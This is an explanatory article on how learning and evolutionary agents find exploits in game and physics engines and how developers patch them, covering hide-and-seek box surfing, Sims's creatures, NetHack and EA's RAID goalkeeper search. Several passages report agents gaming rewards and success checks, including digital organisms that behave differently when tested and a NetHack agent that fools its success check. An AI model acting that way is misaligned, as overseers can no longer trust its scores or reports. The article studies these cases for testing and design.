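# Patching Game and Physics Engine Exploits That AI Agents Find, and What They Find Next

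## How agents find exploits and what a patch changes

A game engine or physics engine is a program that computes how things move, what they hit and which rules apply in a simulated world. Researchers train agents inside such engines because a simulated robot can fall over a million times at little cost. The agents often score well in ways nobody intended, such as slipping through a wall or gaining energy from a collision that should have supplied none. A repeatable trick of this kind is called an exploit. A patch is any change meant to stop an exploit, whether to the engine's code, the level, the rules, the reward or the actions available to the agent. When developers patch one exploit and train again, they often find another.

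### Two ways of searching

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the simulated world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy, the rule that picks its actions, is usually a neural network with many adjustable values. At first the actions are close to random. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the values so that actions that led to high reward become more likely, and the agent tries again. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the goal as a policy that earns the most reward over the long run. Training can repeat this cycle many millions of times. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at hide-and-seek for about 380 million rounds before one of the agents' stranger tricks appeared.

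Evolutionary search works on a population of candidates, which may be control programs, body shapes or both. The researcher scores every candidate with a fitness function, copies the best ones with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls.

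Neither method distinguishes cheating from legitimate play. A human player who walks through a wall knows that something has gone wrong, but the training algorithm uses only the score. Even an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per round would happen about 380 times in a run as long as Baker's, and training can build on any accident that raises the score.

### One step of a physics engine

Engines advance the world in small jumps of time. According to Box3D's *Simulation*, the manual of a physics engine for games, a step of 1/60 of a second usually gives good results, with each step divided into four sub-steps. Within a step the engine adds up the forces on each body (gravity, motors, friction, anything the designer's own code adds) and works out the acceleration *a*. It then moves the body forward by the time step *h*:

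new velocity = old velocity + *h* × *a*

new position = old position + *h* × new velocity

A contact solver computes the pushes that stop bodies from sinking into each other and separate any that already overlap. Engines run it at different points in the simulation step.

Real motion is continuous, but a physics engine computes it in steps, which can add energy. A weight on a frictionless spring should swing forever with the same energy. Under explicit Euler, the crudest updating rule, the engine moves the weight using its old velocity instead of its new one. Each step then multiplies the energy by 1 + (*hω*)², where *h* is the time step in seconds and *ω* is 2π times the number of swings per second. At one swing per second and sixty steps per second, this adds 1.1% per step and nearly doubles the energy every second. At five swings per second, it adds 27% per step. Halving the time step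 roughly halves the growth rate per second but never brings it to zero.

MuJoCo, the engine that Baker and colleagues used, leaves out explicit Euler, which its technical manual, *Computation*, describes as strictly worse than the version that uses the new velocity. Even so, only one of the engine's four updating rules conserves energy well for a complicated pendulum among MuJoCo's examples. Under two of the others the pendulum soon becomes unstable, and under the third it loses energy.

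Finite time steps also let fast objects pass through thin ones. A ball moving at 30 metres a second covers half a metre in 1/60 of a second, so it can be in front of a wall at one step and behind it at the next. Box3D guards against this by sweeping each moving shape along its path, but by default only against static bodies, because checking every moving pair would take too much time.

Overlap between shapes can also add energy to a simulation. The Rapier physics engine tolerates an overlap of 0.005 of a length unit by default, and MuJoCo's designers allow penetration on purpose, since real materials give a little when pressed. Deeper overlaps have to be pushed apart. In a 2024 comparison of contact solvers for Box2D, the two-dimensional engine he wrote, Erin Catto describes a method called Baumgarte stabilisation, which takes little computation. The solver adds a separating speed equal to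 a fraction of the overlap divided by the time step. With his fraction of 0.2 and sixty steps a second, two shapes that overlap by 10 centimetres separate at 1.2 metres per second, with kinetic energy that nothing else in the simulation lost. Catto's early replacement for this method moves the shapes apart without giving them any speed, but it can still raise a body slightly and so add some potential energy.

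Round-off is a smaller flaw of the same kind. At 30 kilometres from the centre of the world, a position stored in metres as a standard 32-bit floating-point number can change only in steps of about 2 millimetres, so a slow body there may not move at all. Catto found objects floating in one of his solvers because of such errors. He fixed this by making the solver work with the change in position instead of the position, then did the same in his other seven solvers.

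In nature, every force comes with an equal and opposite force, but a physics engine enforces this only where someone has coded it. To move a character, designers often apply a force to the character and to nothing else. Baker and colleagues did this even for agents that were off the ground, and their agents learned to ride around on boxes they were gripping, a trick now known as box surfing.

Some of these departures are mistakes, but others come from approximations the engine needs in order to run, and no bug fix can remove them. The Box2D documentation gives three reasons for using approximate methods: speed, equations with no known solution, and constraints with no unique answer.

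### Three kinds of fault

Suppose a simulated robot has to carry parcels across a yard and past a fence to a depot. It might exploit a fault in the engine by jamming a parcel between two crates until the contact solver flings the parcel over the fence. Even if the physics works correctly, the robot might exploit an omission in the rules by going around the end of the fence, because nobody closed off the far side of the yard. It might also exploit a badly chosen reward. If the designers reward every parcel that crosses the depot's line, the robot can keep carrying the same parcel back and forth across it.

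*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term covers exploits of simulator bugs, such as a walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments and class both engine bugs and missing rules as environment flaws, though they concede that the distinction is "fuzzy".

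In one of Dharna and colleagues' own cases, researchers were training agents to control armies in StarCraft II, and the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over and won the fights. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer step in. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as an environment problem because of that fix. They write that it would have counted as a reward problem if the researchers had penalized the agents for leaving.

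The flying parcel is a similar case. The developers could cap the speed at which the solver separates objects, move the crates, forbid the robot to press parcels against things, or give no reward for parcels that arrive by air. The exploit is the same whichever fix they choose, so its label partly reflects that choice. If they change only the reward, the solver can still fling other objects.

### Early cases

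Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved block-bodied creatures that swam, walked and jumped in a simulated world. He wrote in 1994 that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors. He considered this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics model, though not necessarily a practical one. On his web page for the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, he still points visitors to video "bloopers" in which the creatures cheat.

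Lehman and colleagues later collected the details. Sims's engine at first used a simple Euler method, and swimmers evolved that twitched small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy and shot them through the water. Twitching probably worked because the error grows with the square of the frequency, as in the spring arithmetic above. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, triggering a collision error that threw them into the air. After Sims patched both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that broke no physical law. The engine he described in 1994 used a more accurate update rule that estimated its own error and adjusted the time step accordingly.

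Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine registered a collision. The engine then pushed the cells back up, and the robots vibrated their way across the floor. The patch increased damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and revised the time step calculation. These changes made the push weaker, rarer or harder to trigger, but didn't remove it, because an engine that lets bodies overlap needs some way to separate them.

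Other patches led to new exploits. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists trusted. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid that, but the next search returned very low energies that violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He first measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating whenever they met the test's fixed inputs. He randomised the inputs, and organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. His third fix compared organisms with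 their ancestors during the run itself, and it worked.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes show that a second exploit follows some patches and not others, but a sample selected this way can't be used to estimate how often.

They do fit a simple account, in which a patch lowers the score of some policies but doesn't raise the score of the behaviour the designers want. The next search then tends towards the highest-scoring policy it can reach. For Sims's creatures, that was real swimming. For the carbon atoms, it was another impossible arrangement, probably because a search for the lowest possible energy leads directly to extreme arrangements that nobody had checked. So when an agent plays fair after a patch, there may be no exploits left, the remaining ones may score lower than fair play, or the search may have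 missed them.

### The cycle and two senses of convergence

The work of patching, done in full, runs in a loop:

1. Run a searcher in the engine. The searcher can be a learning agent, an evolutionary algorithm, a language model, a human player or a fuzzer, which is a program that feeds software large numbers of odd inputs.
2. Look at what scores well and pick out the exploits.
3. Diagnose each exploit, down to the line of code, the missing rule or the reward term that permits it.
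4. Choose a fix.
5. Test the fix. It should stop the exploit and also its variants, meaning new exploits that use the same underlying fault, and it should cause no regression, meaning a fault that a later change introduces or brings back.
6. Search again in the patched engine.
7. Judge from the series of finds how many residual exploits remain, and stop or go back to step 2.

If the loop of searching and patching is working, new exploits turn up more and more slowly. This is called convergence, and it can be strong or weak. An engine has converged strongly when no permitted sequence of actions gains reward through behaviour the designers did not intend. It has converged weakly when a stated searcher with a stated budget finds no exploits. Strong convergence implies weak convergence for every searcher, but weak convergence for one searcher doesn't imply strong convergence, however large the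 budget, because a different search might still find an exploit.

Dharna and colleagues retell an example from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Martin Klissarov and colleagues set an agent the task of reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and gave it extra reward for whatever a language model judged to be progress. The agent was recorded as succeeding 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods, but it had stayed on the first level. There it hunted and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other monsters. Eventually something nearby looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success accepted it as the real one. Earlier algorithms had never found this exploit in the same environment, so the flaw had gone unnoticed. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their method found it because it explored more deeply.

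A claim that patching converges should therefore specify the searcher and its budget. It is still unclear whether repeated patching can achieve convergence in the strong sense or only produces subtler exploits. It is also unclear for which searchers patching can achieve convergence in the weak sense.

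## Hide-and-seek: which exploits were fixed and which were left in

Agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (Baker et al., released in 2019 and published in 2020) found at least four exploits, and the researchers documented a fix for only one. They left the best known, box surfing, in the game. There seems to be no record of whether the other two were fixed. Dharna and colleagues fairly cite the experiment to show that designing an environment is iterative, but most of the new behaviour in it appeared without any patch.

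### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena simulated in MuJoCo. The arena holds three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls and rooms whose layout changes each round. A round lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody gets a reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. In each later step, every hider gets a reward of 1 if the whole team is out of sight, and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The reward does not depend on what anyone does with boxes or ramps.

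Each agent is a sphere that can move, grab objects and lock them, and it can combine these actions. When an agent moves, the simulation applies a horizontal force or a turning force to it. When it grabs, it takes hold of the closest object within a short reach, and the engine keeps that object at the distance and angle it had when the grab began until the agent lets go. When it locks an object in place, only its own team can unlock it.

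All the agents shared one policy and learned by playing each other, so both hiders and seekers were searching for exploits. A trick that helped the seekers lowered the hiders' reward, and training then favoured any hider behaviour that defeated it.

### Running away for ever

In the earliest builds the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to pick up a wall during their head start and run backwards with it indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. OpenAI listed the trick among the surprising behaviours in its blog post on the project. In the version of that list reproduced by Packt Hub, a technology news site, the object was a box, and hiders learned to run off with it only "in rare cases". Both accounts can be true if hiders found the trick in few training runs but always won once they had found it.

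This is the exploit with a documented patch. The researchers put walls around the arena and gave a reward of −10 to agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square. Dharna and colleagues guess that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls. But Baker and colleagues say they randomised the outer walls, including whether there were any, so in some rounds the penalty was probably the only thing keeping agents in.

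The patch stopped the hiders from using unlimited distance. In some simplified versions of the game, with one agent per team and no walls, they still settled on running away while using boxes as movable shields. This is the same strategy as the earlier exploit, except that the floor is no longer infinite. Baker and colleagues treat it as an unsophisticated strategy rather than an exploit, which seems right within a bounded arena.

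Another variant of the game gives some idea of how a reward penalty affects a search. The seekers scored by eating food pellets scattered over the middle of the arena, and the hiders had to protect the food. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. No rule forbade this, and Baker and colleagues write that it completely surprised them.

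The hiders in this variant lost reward if they went too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. The researchers had added this penalty to keep them near the food, not to stop them trapping seekers, but it did make the trap more awkward to build. They also tried the game without the penalty, and with the penalty in force from the first step:

| Penalty for hiders near the wall | Training samples before the trap appeared |
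|---|---|
| None | 35 billion |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion |
| Throughout the round | 140 billion |

Each stricter penalty doubled the training the hiders needed to learn the trap, but they learned it every time. Under the strictest penalty, they stayed in the middle of the arena and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers into the corner. If the penalty had been meant to stop the trapping, anyone who tested it with 100 billion samples would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

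### Ramps through the wall

OpenAI's post also describes two exploits that involve ramps. Hiders learned to remove ramps from the play area. Dharna and colleagues explain that a hider pushed the ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The evidence for launching is thin. Packt Hub and Tech Monitor both reported it in nearly the same words, so the claim appears to rest on a single caption in OpenAI's post.

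Nobody has published the mechanics of either trick, so this explanation is a guess based on how contact solvers generally work. Both tricks look like side effects of the push that separates overlapping bodies. If a hider presses a ramp hard enough into a corner, the nearest way out of the overlap may be on the far side of the wall. If a seeker jams a ramp against a wall, the separating push may point partly upward.

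It is unclear whether OpenAI patched either one. Baker and colleagues describe no fix in the paper or its appendices. They mention that agents exploit inaccuracies in the physics, and leave preventing this to future research. In the notes to its released code, OpenAI describes the main environment as the one in the paper, marks the project as archived and says that no updates are expected. No open issue on the code's public issue list concerns ramps or surfing. Dharna and colleagues, who revisited the case in 2026, quote OpenAI's description of ramp removal and report no patch for it.

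The −10 penalty would not have stopped agents from removing ramps, because Baker and colleagues apply it to agents that leave the arena and do not mention ramps that leave. In a simpler version of the game, with one ramp and a single room in the corner, agents lost reward for taking any object outside. That rule would discourage them from removing the ramp, but Baker and colleagues do not explain why they added it.

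A further clue is that hiders in the published runs of the main game dragged ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there, and seekers later climbed those ramps to get onto boxes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp. If hiders could have reliably pushed both ramps through the wall, seekers would have had no way to start box surfing. So either someone fixed ramp removal without writing it down, or the trick was too fiddly to perform twice in 96 steps. It isn't clear from the published material which is true.

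### The published runs

With the boundary in place, Baker and colleagues trained the agents in three independent runs. They describe six successive strategies, starting with running and chasing, and the table gives the rest. The figure in the last row comes from Quanta Magazine, which also puts surfing slightly later than the paper does, at almost 390 million rounds.

| New strategy | Team | First seen (million rounds) | Gap since the previous one |
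|---|---|---|---|
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 | 25 |
| Climbing into forts with ramps | Seekers | 100 | 75 |
| Locking ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 | 10 |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 | 270 |
| Locking the boxes before building | Hiders | 458 | 78 |

Box surfing is the only exploit among these. The researchers hoped to see the forts, ramp use and locking, or at least included the objects to allow them.

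Seekers started surfing because the hiders had locked the ramps far from the fort. A locked ramp can still be climbed, so a seeker dragged a box to one, went up the ramp and onto the box, grabbed the box while standing on it, and rode it across the arena to the fort, where it jumped in. The fault that made this possible had been there from the first round, but seekers had little reason to surf while they could simply bring a free ramp to the fort.

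### Why the box moves

On the floor, the one-sided move force imitates walking reasonably well. It leaves out the backward push of a walker's feet, but the ground would not have moved anyway, so nothing looks wrong.

On top of a box, the missing push matters. Suppose a seeker of 60 kilograms stands on a box of 40 kilograms, the move action applies 300 newtons, and the friction coefficient is 0.2 everywhere. (These are round numbers for illustration, not OpenAI's settings.) Together they weigh about 980 newtons, so the floor can resist sliding with at most 0.2 × 980 = 196 newtons. If the seeker grabs the box, the two move as one body:

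acceleration = (300 − 196) / (60 + 40) = 1.04 metres per second squared

After two seconds the pair is gliding at about 2 metres per second.

This works only if the seeker grabs the box. To accelerate along with the seeker, the box needs a forward force of about 238 newtons, of which 196 overcome the floor's resistance and 42 speed the box up. The weld can supply that force. Friction between the seeker and the top of the box can supply only 0.2 × 60 × 9.8, or about 118 newtons, which is less than the floor's resistance. Without the grab, the box would stay where it was and the seeker would slide off the front.

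Now take a real person of the same weight on the same box, holding on to it with both hands. To push herself forward with 300 newtons she has to push the box backward with 300 newtons, and whatever force her hands put on the box, the box puts on her hands. For the pair these forces cancel:

300 − 300 = 0

A person standing on a box could not glide across the room by pushing steadily on it, because the only outside horizontal force is friction from the floor, and a steady push gives that friction nothing to resist. She might move the box in jerks, since a sudden lurch can overcome the floor's friction while a slow recovery does not. The seeker moves as if someone outside the box were pulling it with a rope.

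Box surfing came from how the designers chose to move the agents, as OpenAI also explained. Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator, which seems slightly off because MuJoCo computed a correct motion from the forces it received. A designer could have removed the exploit without changing MuJoCo, for instance by cutting the move force whenever an agent is off the ground.

### The hiders' answer

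Nobody removed surfing. The published runs continued with the exploit available, and the hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using before they built their shelter. The news item *Ready or Not* summed up the experiment as agents "eventually hacking the game world's physics", and Dharna and colleagues likewise present surfing as the culmination of the contest and leave out the hiders' response. A reader of either could easily assume that OpenAI then patched surfing, as it had patched the endless floor.

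Unlike a patch, this response leaves surfing possible, and the seekers can ride any box the hiders miss. With up to nine boxes and two ramps in play and only 96 steps to prepare, the hiders do miss some. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Surfing therefore still worked for the seekers in some rounds, particularly against small teams. The defence also takes up preparation time that a change to the move force would have saved.

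The researchers do not seem to have been in a hurry to remove box surfing. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it and found it exciting. The paper describes surfing as one of the six strategies that demonstrate growing complexity, and a few pages later as an example of unwanted behaviour that future environments ought to prevent. Both descriptions are reasonable because the project's purpose was to see what competition would produce. A studio about to release a game would presumably have seen surfing only as unwanted behaviour.

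### How long to keep searching

Box surfing emerged 270 million rounds after ramp locking. Baker and colleagues had at first believed that ramp locking would be the last new strategy, understandably, since the seekers appeared to have lost the only tool that could get them into a fort.

A gap that long makes it hard to set a rule for when to stop. The longest earlier wait for a new strategy was 75 million rounds, so a cautious team might have decided to stop after three times that long with nothing new. It would have seen three new strategies in the first 110 million rounds and none in the next 225 million. It would then have stopped at 335 million rounds, 45 million rounds before surfing appeared, and reported with seemingly good evidence that the game was free of this exploit.

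The exact timings are less certain than they look. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues report that their standard set-up took 132.3 million rounds and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, rather than 110 million rounds. If the count started there, the stopping rule would have ended the search at about 357 million rounds and still missed surfing. At the same speed, 380 million rounds would take about four days.

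A smaller search would not have got that far. The researchers varied the batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each adjustment of the policy. The standard batch was 64,000 chunks of ten steps each, and halving it made little difference to the number of rounds needed. At 16,000 and 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence, the stage before surfing. The paper describes these runs as never converging, but OpenAI's post says only that they did not get there in the allotted number of rounds, so they might have done so eventually. Still, a team limited to batches that small would have seen its agents stall and had no reason to suspect a problem with the move force.

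The agents' progress depended on the training method as well as its scale. During training, a second network estimated each agent's future reward, and in the standard set-up this network received information about the whole arena, including whatever was hidden from the agent. When the researchers restricted the network to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computing never progressed beyond using ramps, even though their own observations and permitted actions were unchanged.

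Baker and colleagues also simplified the world while keeping the batch size constant. As long as the walls varied, all six strategies still appeared with one agent per team, even when the number and shape of the boxes were also fixed. Without walls, games with one to three agents per team produced only four strategies, without surfing, and games with one agent per team produced two. The move force and the grab worked the same way in all these worlds, as far as the paper indicates. The layout affected whether agents discovered the fault, probably because walls make forts easier to build, and seekers have no need to climb into anything if there are no good forts.

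A claim of weak convergence has to include the batch size and the layout of the training levels as well as the training budget. "Reinforcement learning for 300 million rounds" would be too vague, because it covers both runs that were progressing toward box surfing and runs that had stopped progressing at ramp use.

Baker and colleagues think the strategy space is inherently bounded and that the game in its current form will probably not produce more than six strategies. They may well be right, since there are only a few kinds of object, and once every box and ramp is locked a seeker has nothing left to move. But they offer no proof, and they had earlier expected the sequence to end at four. Their six strategies also leave out endless running, ramp removal and ramp launching, which they had already seen. Even if the number of broad strategies is limited, agents could still find another odd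 collision in a corner to exploit.

The hide-and-seek case offers less evidence about patching than its fame suggests. It contains one complete patch-and-rediscover cycle, in which the researchers closed off the endless floor, trained again and saw other exploits. These were not variants of the old one, since they depended on contact physics and the move force. OpenAI's list doesn't date the ramp tricks, so some of the other exploits may have appeared before the patch.

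The obvious next experiment is to fix the move force, train for another 400 million rounds or more, and see whether the seekers find a different way into the fort, but Baker and colleagues don't report trying this. OpenAI released the code, so in principle anyone could, but a user asked in May 2024 whether anyone can reproduce the original training, and that issue is still open.

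## Using learning agents to find exploits in commercial games

OpenAI could leave box surfing in hide-and-seek because, unlike a game studio, it had no customers to annoy. *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem from inside Electronic Arts (EA), which makes the Battlefield shooters and several sports games. Players find a weakness in a computer-controlled goalkeeper and use it systematically to score. Developers can patch such exploits after release, and EA has also used learning agents to test Battlefield games.

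*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026), EA's most detailed public account of a search for exploits, describes training agents to score against the computer's goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers already look for weaknesses in this goalkeeper by hand, and they have to repeat the work whenever developers change its behaviour or the game around it. The search targeted bad decisions by the goalkeeper rather than faulty collisions, but anyone searching for physics exploits would have to make the same choices about the set-up.

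### Setting up a search

The NHL agent controls one forward, alone against the goalkeeper, and starts each attempt near the centre line. It receives its last eight actions and the position, velocity and orientation of the puck, net and goalkeeper relative to its own player, but no image of the rink.

The agent can use most of the controls on a human player's game controller. One stick steers the skater and the other moves the hockey stick, while four buttons and a trigger perform dekes, which are feints that draw the goalkeeper out of position. The researchers let the agent act only once every five frames and smoothed its stick movements, so that it couldn't win through inhuman reflexes. Fixing an exploit that no human can perform would waste the developers' time.

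The agent earns a reward for every goal. Goals are rare at first, so it also earns some reward for moving the puck closer to the net and some for each shot, based on the game's own estimate of the chance of scoring. This estimate could conceivably steer the search away from the most interesting exploits, since testers want to know about shots that the game rates poorly but the goalkeeper still can't stop. The reward for goals should partly offset this.

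The agent still has no definition of an exploit. A shot that goes in nine times out of ten might exploit a fault in the goalkeeper, or it might be how the designers want skilled players to score. Fuchs and colleagues leave the decision to a human expert, who watches the strategies after training. They considered writing a definition into the reward, but exploits vary so much that they are hard to define in advance.

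### Twenty runs, two shots

The researchers first trained 20 agents independently using Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that encourages an agent to vary its actions while it learns. Each agent had a different random seed and took between 16 and 152 minutes to train.

All 20 agents ended up with one of two shots. Nine took a snap shot, a quick shot with little backswing, from the left side of the goal. The other 11 took a backhand shot from the right.

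More runs of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped much. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, so an agent is unlikely to settle on a shot that scores slightly less often than these two, even if it is just as much of an exploit. Developers would have to improve the goalkeeper against both shots before another search was likely to reveal the next weakness, then repeat the process. If they decided that one of the two was a legitimate way to score, they would leave it in, and agents would keep settling on it.

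### How RAID works

Fuchs and colleagues' answer is Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery, or RAID, which trains agents one after another and stops paying for strategies that earlier agents have found. It works as follows:

1. Begin with a list of known strategies. The list can be empty, or testers can fill it with exploits the studio hasn't fixed yet and with shots the designers want to keep.
2. Train a new agent from scratch. Stop when it reaches a 90% scoring chance or goes 50,000 training steps without improving.
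3. Take the agent's best version and let it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record the average position of the shots and the most common type of shot.
4. Add this strategy to the list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of its attempts.
5. Train the next agent with the same reward as before, except that it gets nothing for a shot of the same type within 2 metres of one on the list. Then go back to step 3.

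A strategy with shot type *t* and position *p* therefore counts as new if, for every listed strategy with type *t′* and position *p′*,

*t* ≠ *t′* or distance(*p*, *p′*) > 2 metres.

The 2-metre limit came from the NHL development team's feedback. There are more general ways to make agents differ from one another, but Fuchs and colleagues wanted a rule that a tester with no background in machine learning could understand and adjust. The list also stays fixed while each agent trains. In some earlier methods, the measure of difference changes during training, which can make training unstable.

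Each entry on the list stands in for a patch. The shot still beats the goalkeeper, but the next agent has no reason to use it, so the search can continue without waiting for a developer. A real patch would change the goalkeeper, and a goalkeeper that covers the left side better may leave a gap somewhere else. RAID is useful for finding several weaknesses in one build, but it can't reveal the gaps a patch would create, because the goalkeeper stays the same in every run.

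### What the agents found

The researchers ran RAID from two random seeds on a single PC with one high-end graphics card. The first search trained 30 agents in 48 hours and the second trained 10 in 14 hours. Besides the two shots from the ordinary runs, the searches found eight more strategies within ten runs.

In the longer search, all of the first ten agents scored often enough to reach the 10% cut-off for the list. Six of the next ten did, and three of the last ten, after which the researchers stopped the search by hand. The falling yield gives some information about how many strategies were left, but a run can also fail because the agent got stuck while learning. RAID therefore leaves failed strategies off its list, so that a later agent can try the same shot again and perhaps do better.

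When Fuchs and colleagues first ran RAID and showed the results to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. These exploits were still in the game because the researchers had used an outdated build. The result is encouraging because people at the studio had independently judged these weaknesses worth reporting. But it shows only that RAID can rediscover known exploits. Fuchs and colleagues don't report how many exploits the human testers had found in total, so nobody outside EA can work out what share RAID recovered. They also don't report whether any of the other strategies was an exploit that the testers had missed. They keep the six exploits secret so that players can't use them.

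The number of strategies can also differ from the number of faults. Two backhand shots from spots 3 metres apart count as two strategies, even if the goalkeeper fails to stop both for the same reason. Conversely, the rule could miss a second fault involving the same type of shot from nearby. It does allow some variety in how agents reach a spot. Agents 12 and 13 shot from almost the same place, but one skated in from one side for a backhand and the other from the opposite side for a snapshot.

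Some agents surprised the researchers by learning to score without shooting. The software at first recorded a strategy only when the agent took a shot, so it had no proper entry for these goals and couldn't exclude them. If there is no shot, RAID now uses the puck's last position before the goal.

The eighth agent in the second search learned to take wrist shots from either of two places, depending on where it started. RAID recorded the average position, but about a third of the shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around it, so later agents could still earn reward for them.

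This can happen when an agent shoots from two spots. Suppose it takes two thirds of its shots from spot A and one third from spot B, *d* metres away. The average position is then *d*/3 from A and 2*d*/3 from B, so B lies outside the circle once the spots are more than 3 metres apart. If the agent divides its shots equally, both spots lie outside once they are more than 4 metres apart, and the next agent could learn exactly the same behaviour and still receive the full reward. Fuchs and colleagues raise that last case only as a hypothetical. They suggest grouping shots into clusters before recording them, which would presumably give each spot its own entry.

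### Searching again after a fix

It would be natural to test a fix by running RAID again and checking whether the exploit is gone. Fuchs and colleagues warn against this. Their two searches mostly found similar strategies, but in a different order, and each found at least one that the other missed, although both faced the same goalkeeper. (One of the unmatched strategies was the one with two shooting positions, so the averaging may account for part of the mismatch.)

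The backhand appeared in 11 of the 20 ordinary runs. If developers saw it in one run, changed nothing and trained another agent, they would have about a 45% chance of not seeing it again. They would need to train four new agents to bring the chance of missing it in every run below 5%. The backhand was the most common result, so a rarer exploit would take many more runs.

Replaying the old agent isn't a reliable test of a patch either. Its policy is closely fitted to the goalkeeper it trained against, so even a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make it fail. If developers make the goalkeeper step forward a little sooner, the old agent may mistime its feint and miss. The patch would then look successful, even though a human could adjust the timing and keep scoring with the same trick.

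EA's testers therefore still have to copy the strategy by hand and check whether it works on the new build, although RAID saves them some of the searching.

### Rewarding coverage instead of winning

An agent that is rewarded for scoring goals has no incentive to investigate a hole in the boards unless going through it helps the agent score. Several earlier projects tried to cover more of a game by rewarding exploration, either alone or together with progress.

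*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search to train agents that both progress through a game and explore it. Some bugs appear only after a player has completed a difficult task, so an agent that explores without learning to play never reaches them. An agent trained only to win may take the same safe route every time and miss bugs elsewhere. The researchers studied 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and derived four test oracles, which are automatic checks for faults. In tests on one simple game and two popular commercial ones, the system found three previously unknown bugs, which the developers confirmed.

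*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that researchers at EA trained with controller inputs in four test maps. One agent walked through a wall that lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape an engine uses to detect contact. In another map, agents found all five places where a player could get stuck. The agents earned rewards for progress towards a goal, so any extra coverage was a by-product of learning to reach it.

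A year later, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded coverage directly. They built a map 500 metres square and 50 metres high, with jumps, climbable walls and lifts. The software kept a list of places that agents had visited, adding a new one whenever an agent was more than 5 metres from all the others. The reward for reaching a place was

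reward = 0.5 × (1 − *N*/500),

where *N* is the number of visits so far. A new place was worth almost 0.5, and a place with 500 visits was worth nothing. Each attempt lasted one minute of game time, and the next one began at a place already on the list, with preference for those that had few visits.

With 320 agents training at once, the search covered about 90% of the map in 24 hours. Agents that acted at random had the same help with starting positions but covered only the easy-to-reach parts.

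The researchers had planted some faults in the map, and the agents escaped through one of them, a wall segment with no collision box. The agents also found faults that nobody had planted. In an early version of the map, they got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. The cause was probably the push the engine applies to separate overlapping bodies, which may also have been behind the ramp tricks in hide-and-seek. The researchers closed the gap between the objects, which stops the exploit at that spot, but the engine could still do the same thing elsewhere.

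In a second unplanned exploit, agents reached a platform without the lift by climbing a wall at a corner where the slopes were too gentle. Gordillo and colleagues changed the slopes, after which the agents had to take the lift, and published the agents' routes before and after the change. It's a small example, but published before-and-after comparisons of this kind are rare.

Searching for new positions works well for finding holes in a map but poorly for finding a weak goalkeeper, because an agent could try every shot in the game from one spot without adding a new place to Gordillo's list. Fuchs and colleagues wanted strategies that score often, and they decided against a coverage reward because it makes agents worse at the original task. A studio with both kinds of problem would need both kinds of search. Later, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent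 Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game than one agent did, and did so faster.

### Moving the agents into production

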